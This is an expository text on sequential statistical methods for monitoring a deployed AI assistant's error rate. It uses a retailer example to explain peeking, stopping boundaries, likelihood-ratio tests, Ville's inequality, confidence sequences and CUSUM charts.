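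Asking for confirmation is legitimate if the stopping rule requires it from the start. In *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) propose a method that stops a test only after a set number of significant results, and calculate its error rate. They compare stopping on favourable readings and continuing on unfavourable ones to "data dredging", or searching a dataset until something looks significant.

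Choosing the comparison period after seeing the data can produce a false alarm or a missed problem. The retailer expects 35 serious errors in a normal week, but over twelve normal weeks the best will typically have about 25 and the worst about 45. An ordinary week looks 40% worse than the best of the twelve, while a troubling week with 45 errors looks normal beside the worst. Both those who want to pause the assistant and those who want to keep it running can find a real week that supports them, which is a strong reason to fix the baseline before the argument starts.

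### An experiment with many slices of a classifier

Live monitoring often involves checking many measures repeatedly. In *The Cost of Adaptivity*, Shihab and Habib (2026) studied an analyst who tracks a classifier's error rate in several slices, such as groups of users or kinds of image, and may inspect any slice at any time. The analyst uses an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for one slice at one time if she chooses both in advance. They measured how often the interval contained the true error rate when she always inspected whatever looked worst.

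This share should have been 95%. With a single slice, it fell to 30% as the data grew to about a million observations, and with ten or more slices, it was at most 0.6%. These results come from 3,000 simulated runs per setting with normally distributed data. They assume an analyst who always finds the worst moment, which is a harsh assumption, but a team that sorts its dashboard by error rate and starts at the top behaves quite similarly.

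Shihab and Habib also tried this on a real, though weak, image classifier, monitoring each of its ten image classes as a slice. They added gradually increasing noise from the halfway point of a 20,000-image stream, which raised the classifier's error rate from 38.5% to 77.8%. In all 200 runs, the ordinary interval caused a false alarm before the noise began, typically after about 320 images.

A method that accounts for free choice of slice and time gave no false alarms before the noise began and detected the decline in all 200 runs. Its typical delay was 7,156 images, by which time the noise had reached about 70% of its final strength. The ordinary interval was useless as a detector here, but the valid method raised an alarm only after the classifier had become much worse.

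### When each user is measured repeatedly

Statisticians have developed sequential tests, which keep the false alarm rate at its intended level despite repeated looks at the data. Spotify, the music streaming company, found that these tests can still fail when each user contributes several measurements. Spotify calls this the "peeking problem 2.0" in *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*.

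Suppose the retailer tracks the share of each customer's conversations that end in a complaint. A customer who has written once without complaining has a value of 0%. If she writes again and complains, her value rises to 50%. A standard sequential test allows for new customers arriving, but it assumes that each customer's value is final when it enters the analysis.

The quantity under test also changes over time. In the first week, the complaint rate covers only new customers. A month later, it includes many who have returned with a second or third problem, which may be harder to solve. The rate can then rise even if the assistant answers every kind of question as well as before. Spotify points out that in a randomised A/B test, the difference between the two groups also becomes a mix of early and later effects that changes over time.

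Spotify simulated experiments with no real effect and up to 20 measurements per user, repeating each setting 1,000 times. When the test used each user's average so far, the false alarm rate rose with the number of measurements. Only a small part of the increase occurred because analyses continued after the last users had joined, when the test had already used its whole allowance for false alarms.

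The inflation was smaller when a user's successive measurements were similar, because a new measurement then changed the user's average less. Treating every measurement as if it came from a different person worked only when successive measurements were uncorrelated.

The retailer can avoid the problem by measuring every customer over the same fixed period, such as the seven days after they first write in. It then has to wait a week for each customer's result and ignore anything that happens later. A longer period discards less data but delays the detection of a fault.

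### Why the estimate at stopping is too high

Even when an alarm is correct, the measurement that triggered it usually exaggerates the fault. Suppose the assistant's error rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%, an average of 7.5 errors in a daily audit of 500 conversations. The rule stops the assistant only when the daily count reaches ten, so the measured error rate is at least 2% whenever the assistant is stopped. On the 22% of days when this happens, the average count is about 11.3, a rate of nearly 2.3%. The retailer would conclude that the error rate had risen by 1.3 percentage points when the true increase was 0.5.

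The exaggeration is greatest for small faults, because their error counts cross the boundary only when chance pushes them up. If the error rate had risen to 4%, the retailer would expect 20 errors a day, and the count would cross the boundary almost every day. The average count at an alarm would then be very close to the true average.

ABtestly, which offers A/B testing software, gives an example in its documentation in which every run contained a real improvement of 10%. When the experimenter stopped at the first significant result, the typical reported improvement was about 20%. Checking daily instead of weekly made little difference, which suggests that the exaggeration came mainly from accepting only significant results. The factor of two applies to those runs, and the exaggeration would be smaller in a larger experiment.

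Skovlund warns that trials stopped early may overestimate a treatment's benefit and lead to overly enthusiastic recommendations. She suggests that repeated testing may partly explain why later studies have often failed to reproduce the results of such trials. A similar exaggeration could make a useless repair look successful to the retailer. After an alarm at 11 errors, the next day's count would probably fall to seven or eight even if nobody had changed anything. To learn how serious the fault is, the retailer should audit new conversations and exclude the day that caused the alarm.

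### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians reject the idea that the number of looks matters. Suppose reviewers compare twelve pairs of answers from an old and a new version of the assistant, and prefer the new version in nine. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new one would be 7.3% if the retailer had planned twelve comparisons, and 3.3% if it had planned to continue until the old version won three times. The same judgments are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

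Bayesian statisticians, who use data to update the probability of a hypothesis, find this absurd. They usually accept the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood function, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. Two likelihood functions that differ only by a constant factor carry the same evidence. The two plans for comparing answers produce likelihood functions that differ only in this way, so by this principle the retailer's reason for stopping should not matter.

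Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name, argued that this principle should replace conventional error rates when interpreting experiments. He wrote that "sequential analysis is a hoax" and that experimenters should feel free to change their stopping rule mid-trial. Armitage (2013) discusses his replies in the interview *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*. He doubted that researchers would communicate better by turning vague prior beliefs into numbers. He also objected that Anscombe's theory could require a trial to continue after a difference of three or four standard errors, when the pressure to stop would be overwhelming.

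Deng, Lu and Chen (2017) proved a more limited claim about A/B tests. As *Peeking at A/B tests* explains, they showed that early stopping under Bayesian monitoring does not change the false discovery rate, which is the share of claimed discoveries that are false. Bayesian monitoring multiplies the prior odds that an effect exists by the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. The result requires that the experimenter use all the data available at the time of stopping and that the decision to stop not depend on future data.

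In a simulation of 100,000 runs, half contained a real effect. Among the runs with a Bayes factor of about 2.1, roughly 4,000 had a real effect and 2,000 did not, which is close to the ratio the factor implies. The ratios stayed close to their theoretical values when runs could stop early.

The result also depends on realistic prior odds. Companies can estimate these from past experiments, and Microsoft has reported that about one in three of its experiments succeeds. An operator has far fewer past faults to learn from. Suppose the retailer assumes a fault in one case in 100 and pauses the assistant when the probability of a fault reaches 90%. If faults actually occur in one case in 1,000, the true probability is then about 47%, so more than half of such alarms are false.

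Bayesian intervals with a vague prior have the same problem. If the retailer treats all error rates as about equally likely beforehand, its Bayesian 95% interval will be nearly the same as the conventional one. Pausing whenever that interval excludes the baseline would again give about a 37% chance of a false alarm within 100 looks.

The Bayesians have a good case about how to interpret a given set of data. But the retailer also has to choose a rule to use for years, and it needs to know how often that rule would pause an assistant that is working properly. That frequency depends on how often the retailer checks the data, whichever theory of evidence it accepts.

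### What false alarms cost

People responsible for safety may object that a needless pause only interrupts the service for a few hours, while a missed fault could harm many customers. They may therefore welcome a test that stops the assistant too readily.

Whether the safety staff are right depends partly on the phone agents who replace the assistant, who misinform 1.5% of callers. If the retailer pauses a sound assistant with a 1% error rate for a day, and all 20,000 conversations move to the phone, 100 more customers receive wrong information. If it leaves a faulty assistant running for a day at double that rate, 100 more customers receive wrong information than during a pause. Catching a fault that would otherwise have lasted 30 days would therefore make up for 30 needless one-day pauses, but catching one that staff would have noticed the next day would make up for only one. These figures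 leave out the longer phone queue, and the safety staff's argument is much stronger when the error is a leaked home address.

Frequent false alarms can also make people stop responding. Penda Health's clinicians often ignored even valid warnings, and staff have less reason to trust a monitor that is usually wrong. In Shihab and Habib's image experiment, an operator using the ordinary interval would have had to either pause a classifier that was working properly in every run or ignore the alarm. An operator who had learned to ignore the alarm would have had no useful warning when the images began to deteriorate.

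An operator who thinks false alarms do little harm can set a higher significance level, such as 20%, and work out how often it will pause the system needlessly. With unplanned testing, the operator can't control the false alarm rate, because it depends on how often staff check, and they will probably check more often when they are already worried. When the evidence is weak, the operator can also issue an alert and investigate further, which is much less disruptive than a pause if the alarm turns out to be false.

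## How stop boundaries are calculated

A stop boundary has to be stricter when the operator checks the data repeatedly than when it checks only once. How much stricter depends on what the operator can decide in advance. If the retailer knows that it will check exactly five times, it can use boundaries that clinical trials have relied on for decades, but it needs a different kind of test if it wants to react to every conversation for as long as the assistant runs.

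### Five planned looks

Suppose the retailer releases a new version of the assistant on a Monday and plans to test it at the end of each working day that week, using all the conversations audited so far. At each look, the retailer calculates z, the number of standard errors by which the error rate exceeds the baseline of 1%. If the retailer looked only once, the boundary at the 5% significance level would be 1.96.

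In 1977 Pocock proposed using one higher boundary at every look, which for five equally spaced looks is 2.41. Two years later O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives its formula as c√(K/j), where K is the number of planned looks, j is the number of the current one, and c is a constant. For five looks c is 2.04, so the boundary falls from 4.56 to 2.04. With 500 audited conversations a day, the retailer would stop the assistant at these error counts:

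| Look | Conversations so far | Errors expected at 1% | Pocock boundary (z) | Stop at | O'Brien-Fleming boundary (z) | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 | 2.41 | 11 | 4.56 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.41 | 18 | 3.23 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 15 | 2.41 | 25 | 2.63 | 26 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20 | 2.41 | 31 | 2.28 | 31 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 25 | 2.41 | 38 | 2.04 | 36 |

These boundaries allow a 5% total chance of a false alarm over the week, split evenly between the two directions. The retailer stops the assistant only when it gets worse, so its chance of a false alarm is 2.5%.

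Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the retailer stops the new version as soon as there are 11 more errors than expected, whatever the day. Pocock's boundary requires six extra errors on Monday but 13 by Friday. If the new version has doubled the error rate to 2%, the chance of stopping it on the first day is about 42% with Pocock's boundary and about 5% with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

Because Pocock's boundary is more sensitive early in the week, it is stricter at the end, when 37 errors would be significant in a single test but do not cross it. With five looks, keeping a 90% chance of detecting a given difference requires a larger maximum sample than a single test does, by about 21% with Pocock's boundary and about 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

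Medical researchers looking for a benefit usually prefer a boundary that is stricter early in the trial. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, point out that results are unstable while the sample is small, so an early claim that a treatment works should meet a stricter standard. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), Pocock came to think his own boundary unsuitable, and monitoring committees usually don't want an apparent benefit to stop a trial very early.

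That argument is weaker when the purpose is to detect harm. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses both kinds of boundary. After a quarter of the patients have enrolled, a difference in serious adverse events crosses the safety boundary at a z of 2.37, while a benefit needs a z of 4.33. The protocol's reason is that the trial does not aim to prove harm definitively. Similarly, the retailer can pause the new version on Monday evening without being certain that it is worse.

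Both boundaries assume that the test statistics follow a normal distribution. Group sequential tests, the family they belong to, typically make this assumption, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). With only five errors expected on Monday, the approximation is inaccurate. Pocock's boundary is meant to cause a false alarm on the first day 0.8% of the time, but the exact chance of 11 or more errors is about 1.3%. An operator who counts rare errors should calculate the boundary from the exact distribution.

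### Looks whose timing is not fixed

The retailer may not manage five equally spaced looks if, for example, reviewers fall behind on Wednesday or a manager wants an extra look before a holiday. In 1983 Lan and DeMets solved this problem with a method called alpha spending, which divides the allowed false alarm rate among the looks. The operator chooses a function that specifies how much of that rate the test may have used by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. The function starts at zero and reaches the full rate when all the data are in.

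At each look, the operator calculates what share of the planned data has arrived and uses the spending function to find the total false-alarm probability allowed by that point. The operator subtracts the probability already used at earlier looks, then sets the boundary so that, if nothing is wrong, the chance of first crossing it at this look equals the amount left. The calculation depends only on the looks so far, so the operator can add unplanned looks.

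One common function approximates Pocock's boundary and another approximates O'Brien and Fleming's. If the total allowed probability of a false positive is 2.5%, the first function allows 0.89% by the time a quarter of the data has arrived and 1.55% by the halfway point, while the second allows only 0.0007% and 0.15%. The quarter-point amounts produce the first boundaries in the chloroquine trial, 2.37 and 4.33.

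Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used alpha spending. It compared standard care with and without a procedure to remove the clot, with looks planned after a quarter, half and three quarters of the intended 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first look, the result was p = 0.004, below the one-sided boundary of 0.0125, and the trial stopped enrolling. The early estimate did not shrink in the final analysis of all 221 enrolled patients, where the odds of a better outcome were 2.28 times as high with the procedure, compared with 2.24 times at the first look.

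Alpha spending lets the operator choose when to look at the data without fixing a schedule in advance, but the timing of a look must not depend on the results so far. If staff add a look because today's count is nearly high enough to stop the assistant, the calculated boundary is no longer valid.

The method also needs a total sample size planned in advance. By the following Monday, the retailer has used up its allowed chance of a false alarm. It could start a new five-day plan every week, but each plan would carry a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over a year would be 73%. Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?* summarises the company's comparison of methods, which found that group sequential tests detect real differences more reliably when the operator can estimate the maximum sample in advance. When it can't, Spotify prefers tests that remain valid at any stopping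 time. An operator can estimate the maximum for a one-week trial of a new release, but not for routine monitoring.

### Updating the evidence after every conversation

The sequential probability ratio test, Wald's wartime method for inspecting supplies, compares two hypotheses that the inspector specifies, such as defect rates of 1% and 2%. After examining each item, the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. The inspector rejects the batch if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise examines another item.

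Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer items on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The exact thresholds are hard to calculate, so Wald suggested approximations. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, his thresholds are 19 and about 0.053. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that these values guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than 10%. Thresholds of 20 and 0.05 keep each rate at or below 5%.

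The retailer has no batch to accept, so it can drop the lower threshold and stop the assistant only when the ratio reaches 20.

For the retailer, the two hypotheses are serious error rates of 1% and 2%. The ratio starts at 1. An error is twice as probable under the second hypothesis, so each error doubles the ratio. A clean conversation is 98% probable under the second hypothesis and 99% under the first, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

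Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying hundreds of such numbers. Each error adds 0.693 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, and each clean conversation subtracts about 0.0102, so one error cancels out about 68 clean conversations. The boundary of 20 becomes 2.996, which five errors within about the first 50 conversations would cross.

### Why a boundary of 20 limits false alarms to 5%

A short argument shows that a sound assistant has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching this boundary.

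If the true error rate is 1%, the next conversation doubles the ratio with probability 0.01 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 with probability 0.99. The average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, so the ratio's expected value after the next conversation equals its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale.

Suppose 1,000 retailers have identical, sound assistants. Each retailer's ratio starts at 1, so the ratios add up to 1,000. A retailer stops when its ratio reaches 20, and its ratio then stays where it is. Each new conversation multiplies the ratios of the retailers who continue by 1 on average, so the expected total remains 1,000 after any number of conversations.

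No ratio can be negative, and each retailer that has stopped adds at least 20 to the total. If the expected number of stopped retailers exceeded 50, they alone would bring the expected total above 1,000. So on average at most 50 in 1,000 retailers, or 5%, ever stop. This holds after any number of conversations, so it holds for as long as the assistant is deployed. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the same argument gives a boundary of 100.

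Jean Ville published the general result in 1939, and statisticians call it Ville's inequality. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average at a single time. Ville's inequality applies to all times together.

The argument needs only an e-process, which is a running score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the operator stops, as long as nothing is wrong. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, compare it to the wealth of a gambler who plays an unfavourable game. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy is expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

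The retailer's actual false alarm rate is about 4%. Each error doubles the ratio, so the ratio usually jumps past 20, perhaps from 15 to 30. De la Peña and colleagues derive an exact equation for this overshoot. If the ratio eventually falls towards zero when there is no alarm, as it does for a sound assistant, the lifetime false alarm rate is 1 divided by the average ratio at a false alarm, which is about 25 here.

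The retailer could therefore lower its boundary to about 16 and still keep false alarms at 5%. Fischer and Ramdas avoid calculating a new boundary by keeping it at 20 and increasing the multiplier for each case instead. They increase it as far as possible while keeping the expected score at 1 or less, with any score above 20 counted as 20. The resulting test never stops later than the original.

### How long detection takes

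If the true rate is 2%, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 per conversation, or 0.003914 when calculated from unrounded values. Dividing the boundary of 2.996 by this gives an average wait of about 765 conversations, or a day and a half of audits. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same formula to choose the threshold for an alert. The formula leaves out the overshoot, which raises the average to about 830. The standard deviation of the wait is around 700 conversations. Any delay before reviewers judge a conversation adds to the wait.

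The retailer's daily boundary of ten errors catches a doubled error rate on 54% of days, so detection takes 1.9 days on average. The ratio test is similarly fast, but its chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the assistant's life, while the daily rule has a 3% chance on every normal day. This comparison assumes that the fault is present from the first conversation. If the fault begins after a long good period, the ratio test takes much longer to detect it because the ratio has fallen far below 1.

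Detection also depends on how close the true rate is to the 2% the retailer specified. The formula gives about 170 conversations at a true rate of 4%, and about 7,500, or fifteen days, at 1.5%. Below 1.44%, the ratio's logarithm falls on average and the ratio may never reach 20, even if the assistant has become worse. This suits a retailer that tolerates rates up to 2%, but one that wants to catch smaller increases has to specify a lower rate.

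A likelihood-ratio test can also cover several rates at once by averaging their likelihood ratios, since the average of several martingales is also a martingale. If the retailer puts half its weight on 1.5% and half on 2%, the ratio for 2% may need to reach as much as 40, instead of 20, to trigger a stop. This adds at most about 180 conversations to the estimated number needed to detect a doubled rate.

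The operator can change its bet during monitoring. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) addresses deployed generative AI, whose inputs and outputs can change in more ways than anyone could list beforehand. It proposes learning from past data which changes to look for, while keeping the false alarm guarantee. The operator may base each bet on everything it has seen so far, as long as it places the bet before seeing the next outcome. If Tuesday's errors are mostly about gift cards, the retailer may start betting on gift card errors on Wednesday, but it cannot rescore Tuesday's results with the new bet.

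Monitoring several measures still requires a higher boundary for each. With 20 measures, the retailer could set each boundary at 400, which keeps the combined false alarm rate to at most 5%. Detection would then take about 1,530 conversations, only twice as many as with a boundary of 20, because detection time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the boundary.

*Who Drifted* (2026) studies pipelines in which one language model judges another's outputs, and how to tell which of the two has changed. It compares several monitors on streams from two datasets, with 60 runs each. When nothing had changed, a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. An e-process raised one in 3% of runs, and it detected 83% to 100% of changes, depending on the dataset and the type of change. A conventional detector tuned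 on extra calibration data also controlled false alarms, but it missed a subtle real change that made the judge more lenient.

### What a wrong baseline does

The 5% limit assumes that the normal error rate is exactly 1%, but the retailer's two weeks of data are also compatible with a rate of 1.2%. At that rate, the average multiplier is 0.012 × 2 + 0.988 × (0.98/0.99), or about 1.002. The expected ratio therefore grows with every conversation even though nothing has gone wrong, so the argument about the 1,000 retailers no longer holds.

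Ville's inequality still gives a limit if the retailer uses a new score, the ratio raised to the power 0.517, because its average multiplier at an error rate of 1.2% is 1. When the ratio reaches 20, the new score reaches 20 to the power 0.517, or about 4.7. The chance of this ever happening is at most 1 divided by 4.7, or about 21%. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the baseline has therefore raised the limit on the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 21%. Allowing for the overshoot, the actual chance rises from about 4% to about 19%.

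The retailer can protect itself by testing 2% against the highest error rate it would still call normal. If it uses 1.2% instead of 1%, the average multiplier is at most 1 for every true rate up to 1.2%, and the 5% limit holds for all of them. However, detecting a rate of 2% then takes an estimated average of about 1,330 conversations, or nearly three days, instead of 765.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) generalizes this idea. Its model specifies a set of acceptable probabilities for the next outcome, given what has happened so far, and the false alarm limit must hold for every process that stays within the set. For the retailer, the limit still holds if the error rate varies between 0.8% and 1.2% from one conversation to the next.

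### Confidence sequences

The ratio test shows whether to stop the assistant, but staff will also want to know the error rate. A confidence sequence gives an interval for that rate after every case, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. Each interval contains the error rates for which a gambler who started with a stake of 1 and bet against that rate would not yet have reached 20.

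Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. The tutorial *Anytime-valid inference for continuous monitoring* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the extra width at 20% to 40% at the planned maximum sample, but its own formula gives about 55% for a 95% confidence sequence, even at the most favorable sample size. With 35 errors in 3,500 conversations, the retailer's interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. This is still below the 2% limit, and the retailer can check it as often as it likes.

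### Sequential tests for software releases at Netflix

Netflix has used confidence sequences to stop faulty software releases. In a canary release, the company tests a new version of an app on a small random group of users while a control group keeps the existing version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers had been repeatedly running tests designed to be used once during these releases to find faults early.

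One measure is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the film. If the new version slightly speeds up playback for most people but makes those with slow connections wait much longer, the average delay may not change. The test therefore compares the whole distribution. For every possible delay, it estimates the share of plays in each group that start within that time, and it puts bands around both curves that stay valid however often anyone checks the results. If the new version's band lies entirely below the other band at any delay, meaning a smaller share of its plays start within that time, the test stops and alerts the developers.

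A test with only this rule would usually run forever on a sound release. Lindon and colleagues add a second rule that ends the test once the bands show that any harmful difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chooses. This also sets a maximum sample size, because the bands narrow at a known rate.

In one real release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer play delays at a significance level of 1%. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug prevented playback on several kinds of device. The test compared the time between successful starts in the two groups and detected the problem after 11.08 seconds. The company's existing method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

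The team also simulated 100 comparisons of two identical groups, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 per group. Two conventional tests at the 5% level produced 64 and 57 false alarms, and the sequential test produced none.

The two releases show what the method can do but not how often it misses a fault, since the paper gives no count of all releases. The test also raised no false alarms in 100 runs, which suggests that it is stricter than it needs to be. According to the paper's formulas, the test's bands at 5,000 observations per group are about 1.9 times as wide as those for a single test, so it needs almost four times as much data for the same precision. Netflix collects that much data in seconds, but an operator whose reviewers read 500 conversations a day would wait a long time.

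The control group is at least as useful to an AI operator as the bands. If a holiday changes what customers ask, it affects both versions, so the retailer does not have to know the normal error rate. Suppose the retailer sends half its customers to each version and audits both equally. If the versions are equally good, each new error is equally likely to come from either, however much the overall rate moves. If the new version makes twice as many errors as the old one, it produces two thirds of the total. A likelihood ratio test of one half against two thirds needs about 53 errors for the ratio to reach 20. At error rates of 1% and 2%, that takes about 3,500 conversations, or a week. Testing without a known error rate makes detection more than four times slower, and the retailer must keep the old version in service.

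Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that their test for playback starts assumes the pattern of gaps between events does not change during the test. This is reasonable for a few seconds, but less so for a rarely used device that takes hours to produce enough data. They do not know how much a change would weaken the guarantee, because it would affect both groups equally.

### An alarm that kept firing

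Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when data violate a test's assumptions. They studied three forecasting models with an adapter, a small program that corrects predictions as new data arrive. A monitor tracked the size of the adapter's errors and raised an alarm when its score reached 20. In the full system, each alarm made the adapter adjust faster for a while.

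The monitor compares each new error with 250 recent ones. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them, and betting on unusual ranks has no expected profit. Ville's inequality would then limit the chance of an alarm to 5% per run.

Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on five real datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic records, with no added errors. They used three random seeds for each combination, for 135 runs in total. Under the guarantee, at most about seven runs should have had an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

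Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real weather changes and nobody had shown that the data were stable. But two further experiments show that this explanation is insufficient. When the researchers gave the monitor artificial errors that really were exchangeable, at most one run in 60 had an alarm, so its basic construction was not at fault. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with a regular pattern, random noise and no change over time, and each of the 60 runs had between 33 and 42 alarms.

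The errors in that last experiment came from the adapter's learning. The size of each error depends on what the adapter learned from earlier ones, so their order carries information. In the runs on real data, each forecast also covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next, which makes consecutive errors similar. Han and Qu did not isolate which part of the system was responsible. Replacing the monitor with two detectors designed for long-running streams did not help, even at a threshold of 100,000.

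Repeated alarms also did damage during one disturbance in the weather data by keeping the adapter in its fast mode. With one forecasting model, the error grew to twelve times what it would have been without the monitor. In all six runs with the other two models, the error passed the limit at which the researchers ended a run. The part of the system that helped, a simple cap on how much an extreme observation could influence the adapter, needed no statistical guarantee.

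These results describe one configuration of one system, and the retailer's assistant does not learn from its own alarms, but its errors can still depend on each other. Suppose late deliveries raise the error rate to 1.5% on half of all days, chosen at random, and the rate is 0.5% on the others. The average is still 1% and both kinds of day are normal, but after an error, the next conversation that day is more likely to contain one. Even if the retailer checks the ratio only at the end of each day, the calculation that gave 21% for the wrong baseline now gives a limit of about 24%.

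Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how often the alarm fires on clean data. The retailer could replay the rule on records from a period when the assistant worked acceptably, keeping each day's conversations together to preserve the differences between good and bad days. If the alarm fires in far more than 5% of replays, the retailer needs a higher boundary or a baseline that allows for bad days.

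## Detecting a fault that begins after a long good period

If a fault doubles the error rate from the first conversation, the retailer's ratio test detects it after about a day and a half of audits. But many faults begin later, with an update or a policy change. By then the test has accumulated a lot of evidence that the assistant is sound, and new evidence has to outweigh all of it.

At the normal error rate of 1%, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio falls by an average of 0.0031 per conversation. After 30 good days, or 15,000 audited conversations, it has fallen to about −47. If the error rate then doubles, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0039 per conversation, so it needs about 12,700 conversations to climb from −47 to the boundary of 3.0. The detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, is therefore about 25 days. If the fault began after a good year instead,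 the delay would be almost ten months.

### The CUSUM chart

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a chart that avoids this problem, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. The retailer adds up the same steps as before, +0.693 for an error and −0.0102 for a clean conversation, but resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + step for conversation n)

The assistant stops when the sum reaches a threshold h. If h is 6.1, for example, it would stop after ten errors within about 90 conversations, or 15 within about 435. A good month leaves the sum near zero rather than far below it, so errors from a fault that begins on day 31 move the sum toward h almost from the start.

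Resetting the sum has the same effect as starting a new ratio test at every conversation and always using the one with the strongest evidence of a fault, so staff don't have to guess when the fault began. The last time the sum rose above zero is also a rough estimate of the starting date, which helps them find the update responsible.

Hospitals use the same chart. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied it to newborns with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. They used births from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline and monitored births in 2005, with separate charts for first-time mothers. They used one sum to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score and another to detect a halving.

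### Average run length

The reset makes a false alarm certain in the long run. While the assistant is sound, the original ratio drifts away from its boundary, but the CUSUM stays close to its threshold, and a chance cluster of errors will eventually push it over. The retailer therefore can't limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%. Instead, it sets the average run length, which is the expected number of conversations before an alarm when nothing is wrong.

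*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average run length is at least e to the power of h, where h is the alarm threshold. Suppose the retailer accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 182,500 audited conversations. The natural logarithm of 182,500 is about 12.1, so a threshold of 12.1 is high enough. If the error rate doubles, the sum rises by an average of 0.0039 per conversation, so it takes about 3,100 conversations, or six days, to reach the threshold.

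This bound is much too cautious for the retailer. Every false alarm begins with an error that lifts the sum from zero. With a sound assistant, such a climb starts about once every 324 conversations and reaches the threshold with a probability of roughly 0.8/e^h. The average run length is therefore about 400 times the bound, and a threshold of 12.1 would cause a false alarm about once in 400 years. A threshold of 6.1 is enough for one false alarm a year. At that threshold, the CUSUM detects a doubled error rate after about 1,380 conversations, or just under three days.

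The lower threshold is more sensitive to a mistake in the baseline. If the normal error rate is really 1.2%, a threshold of 6.1 causes a false alarm about every seven weeks instead of once a year, while false alarms at a threshold of 12.1 are still nearly four years apart.

The CUSUM has good theoretical support. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden was the first to compare detectors by their worst-case average delay at a given average run length. He proved in 1971 that the CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare, and later work showed that it is exactly optimal when the operator knows both the normal and the faulty distribution. Operators rarely know either distribution. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) derives a limit for this case. As false alarms become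 very rare, the delay of any detector grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the average run length. The delay also grows as the faulty behaviour gets closer to something the operator would still call normal.

A CUSUM that averages one false alarm a year can still raise one much sooner. The waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so the retailer has about a 63% chance of one within the first year and an 8% chance within the first month. Other rules with the same average can be much more likely to raise an early false alarm. For example, a rule that stops a fault-free assistant on its first day half the time, and after two years otherwise, also averages about one year to a false alarm.

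*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies a stronger guarantee that excludes such rules. An e-detector is a non-negative score whose expected value, whenever the operator stops, is at most the expected number of cases so far. If the operator raises the alarm when the score reaches b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b. Ramdas also proves that every rule with this kind of guarantee, extended to monitoring periods whose length depends on the data, comes from some e-detector. The CUSUM qualifies, with b = e^h. At a threshold of h = 12.1, the retailer's chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 15,000/182,500, or about 8%, and in practice far lower.

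### Shewhart and EWMA charts

The retailer's rule of stopping the assistant on any day with ten or more errors is a Shewhart chart, which uses only the current day's count. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, points out that such charts are slower because people read them only at the end of each period.

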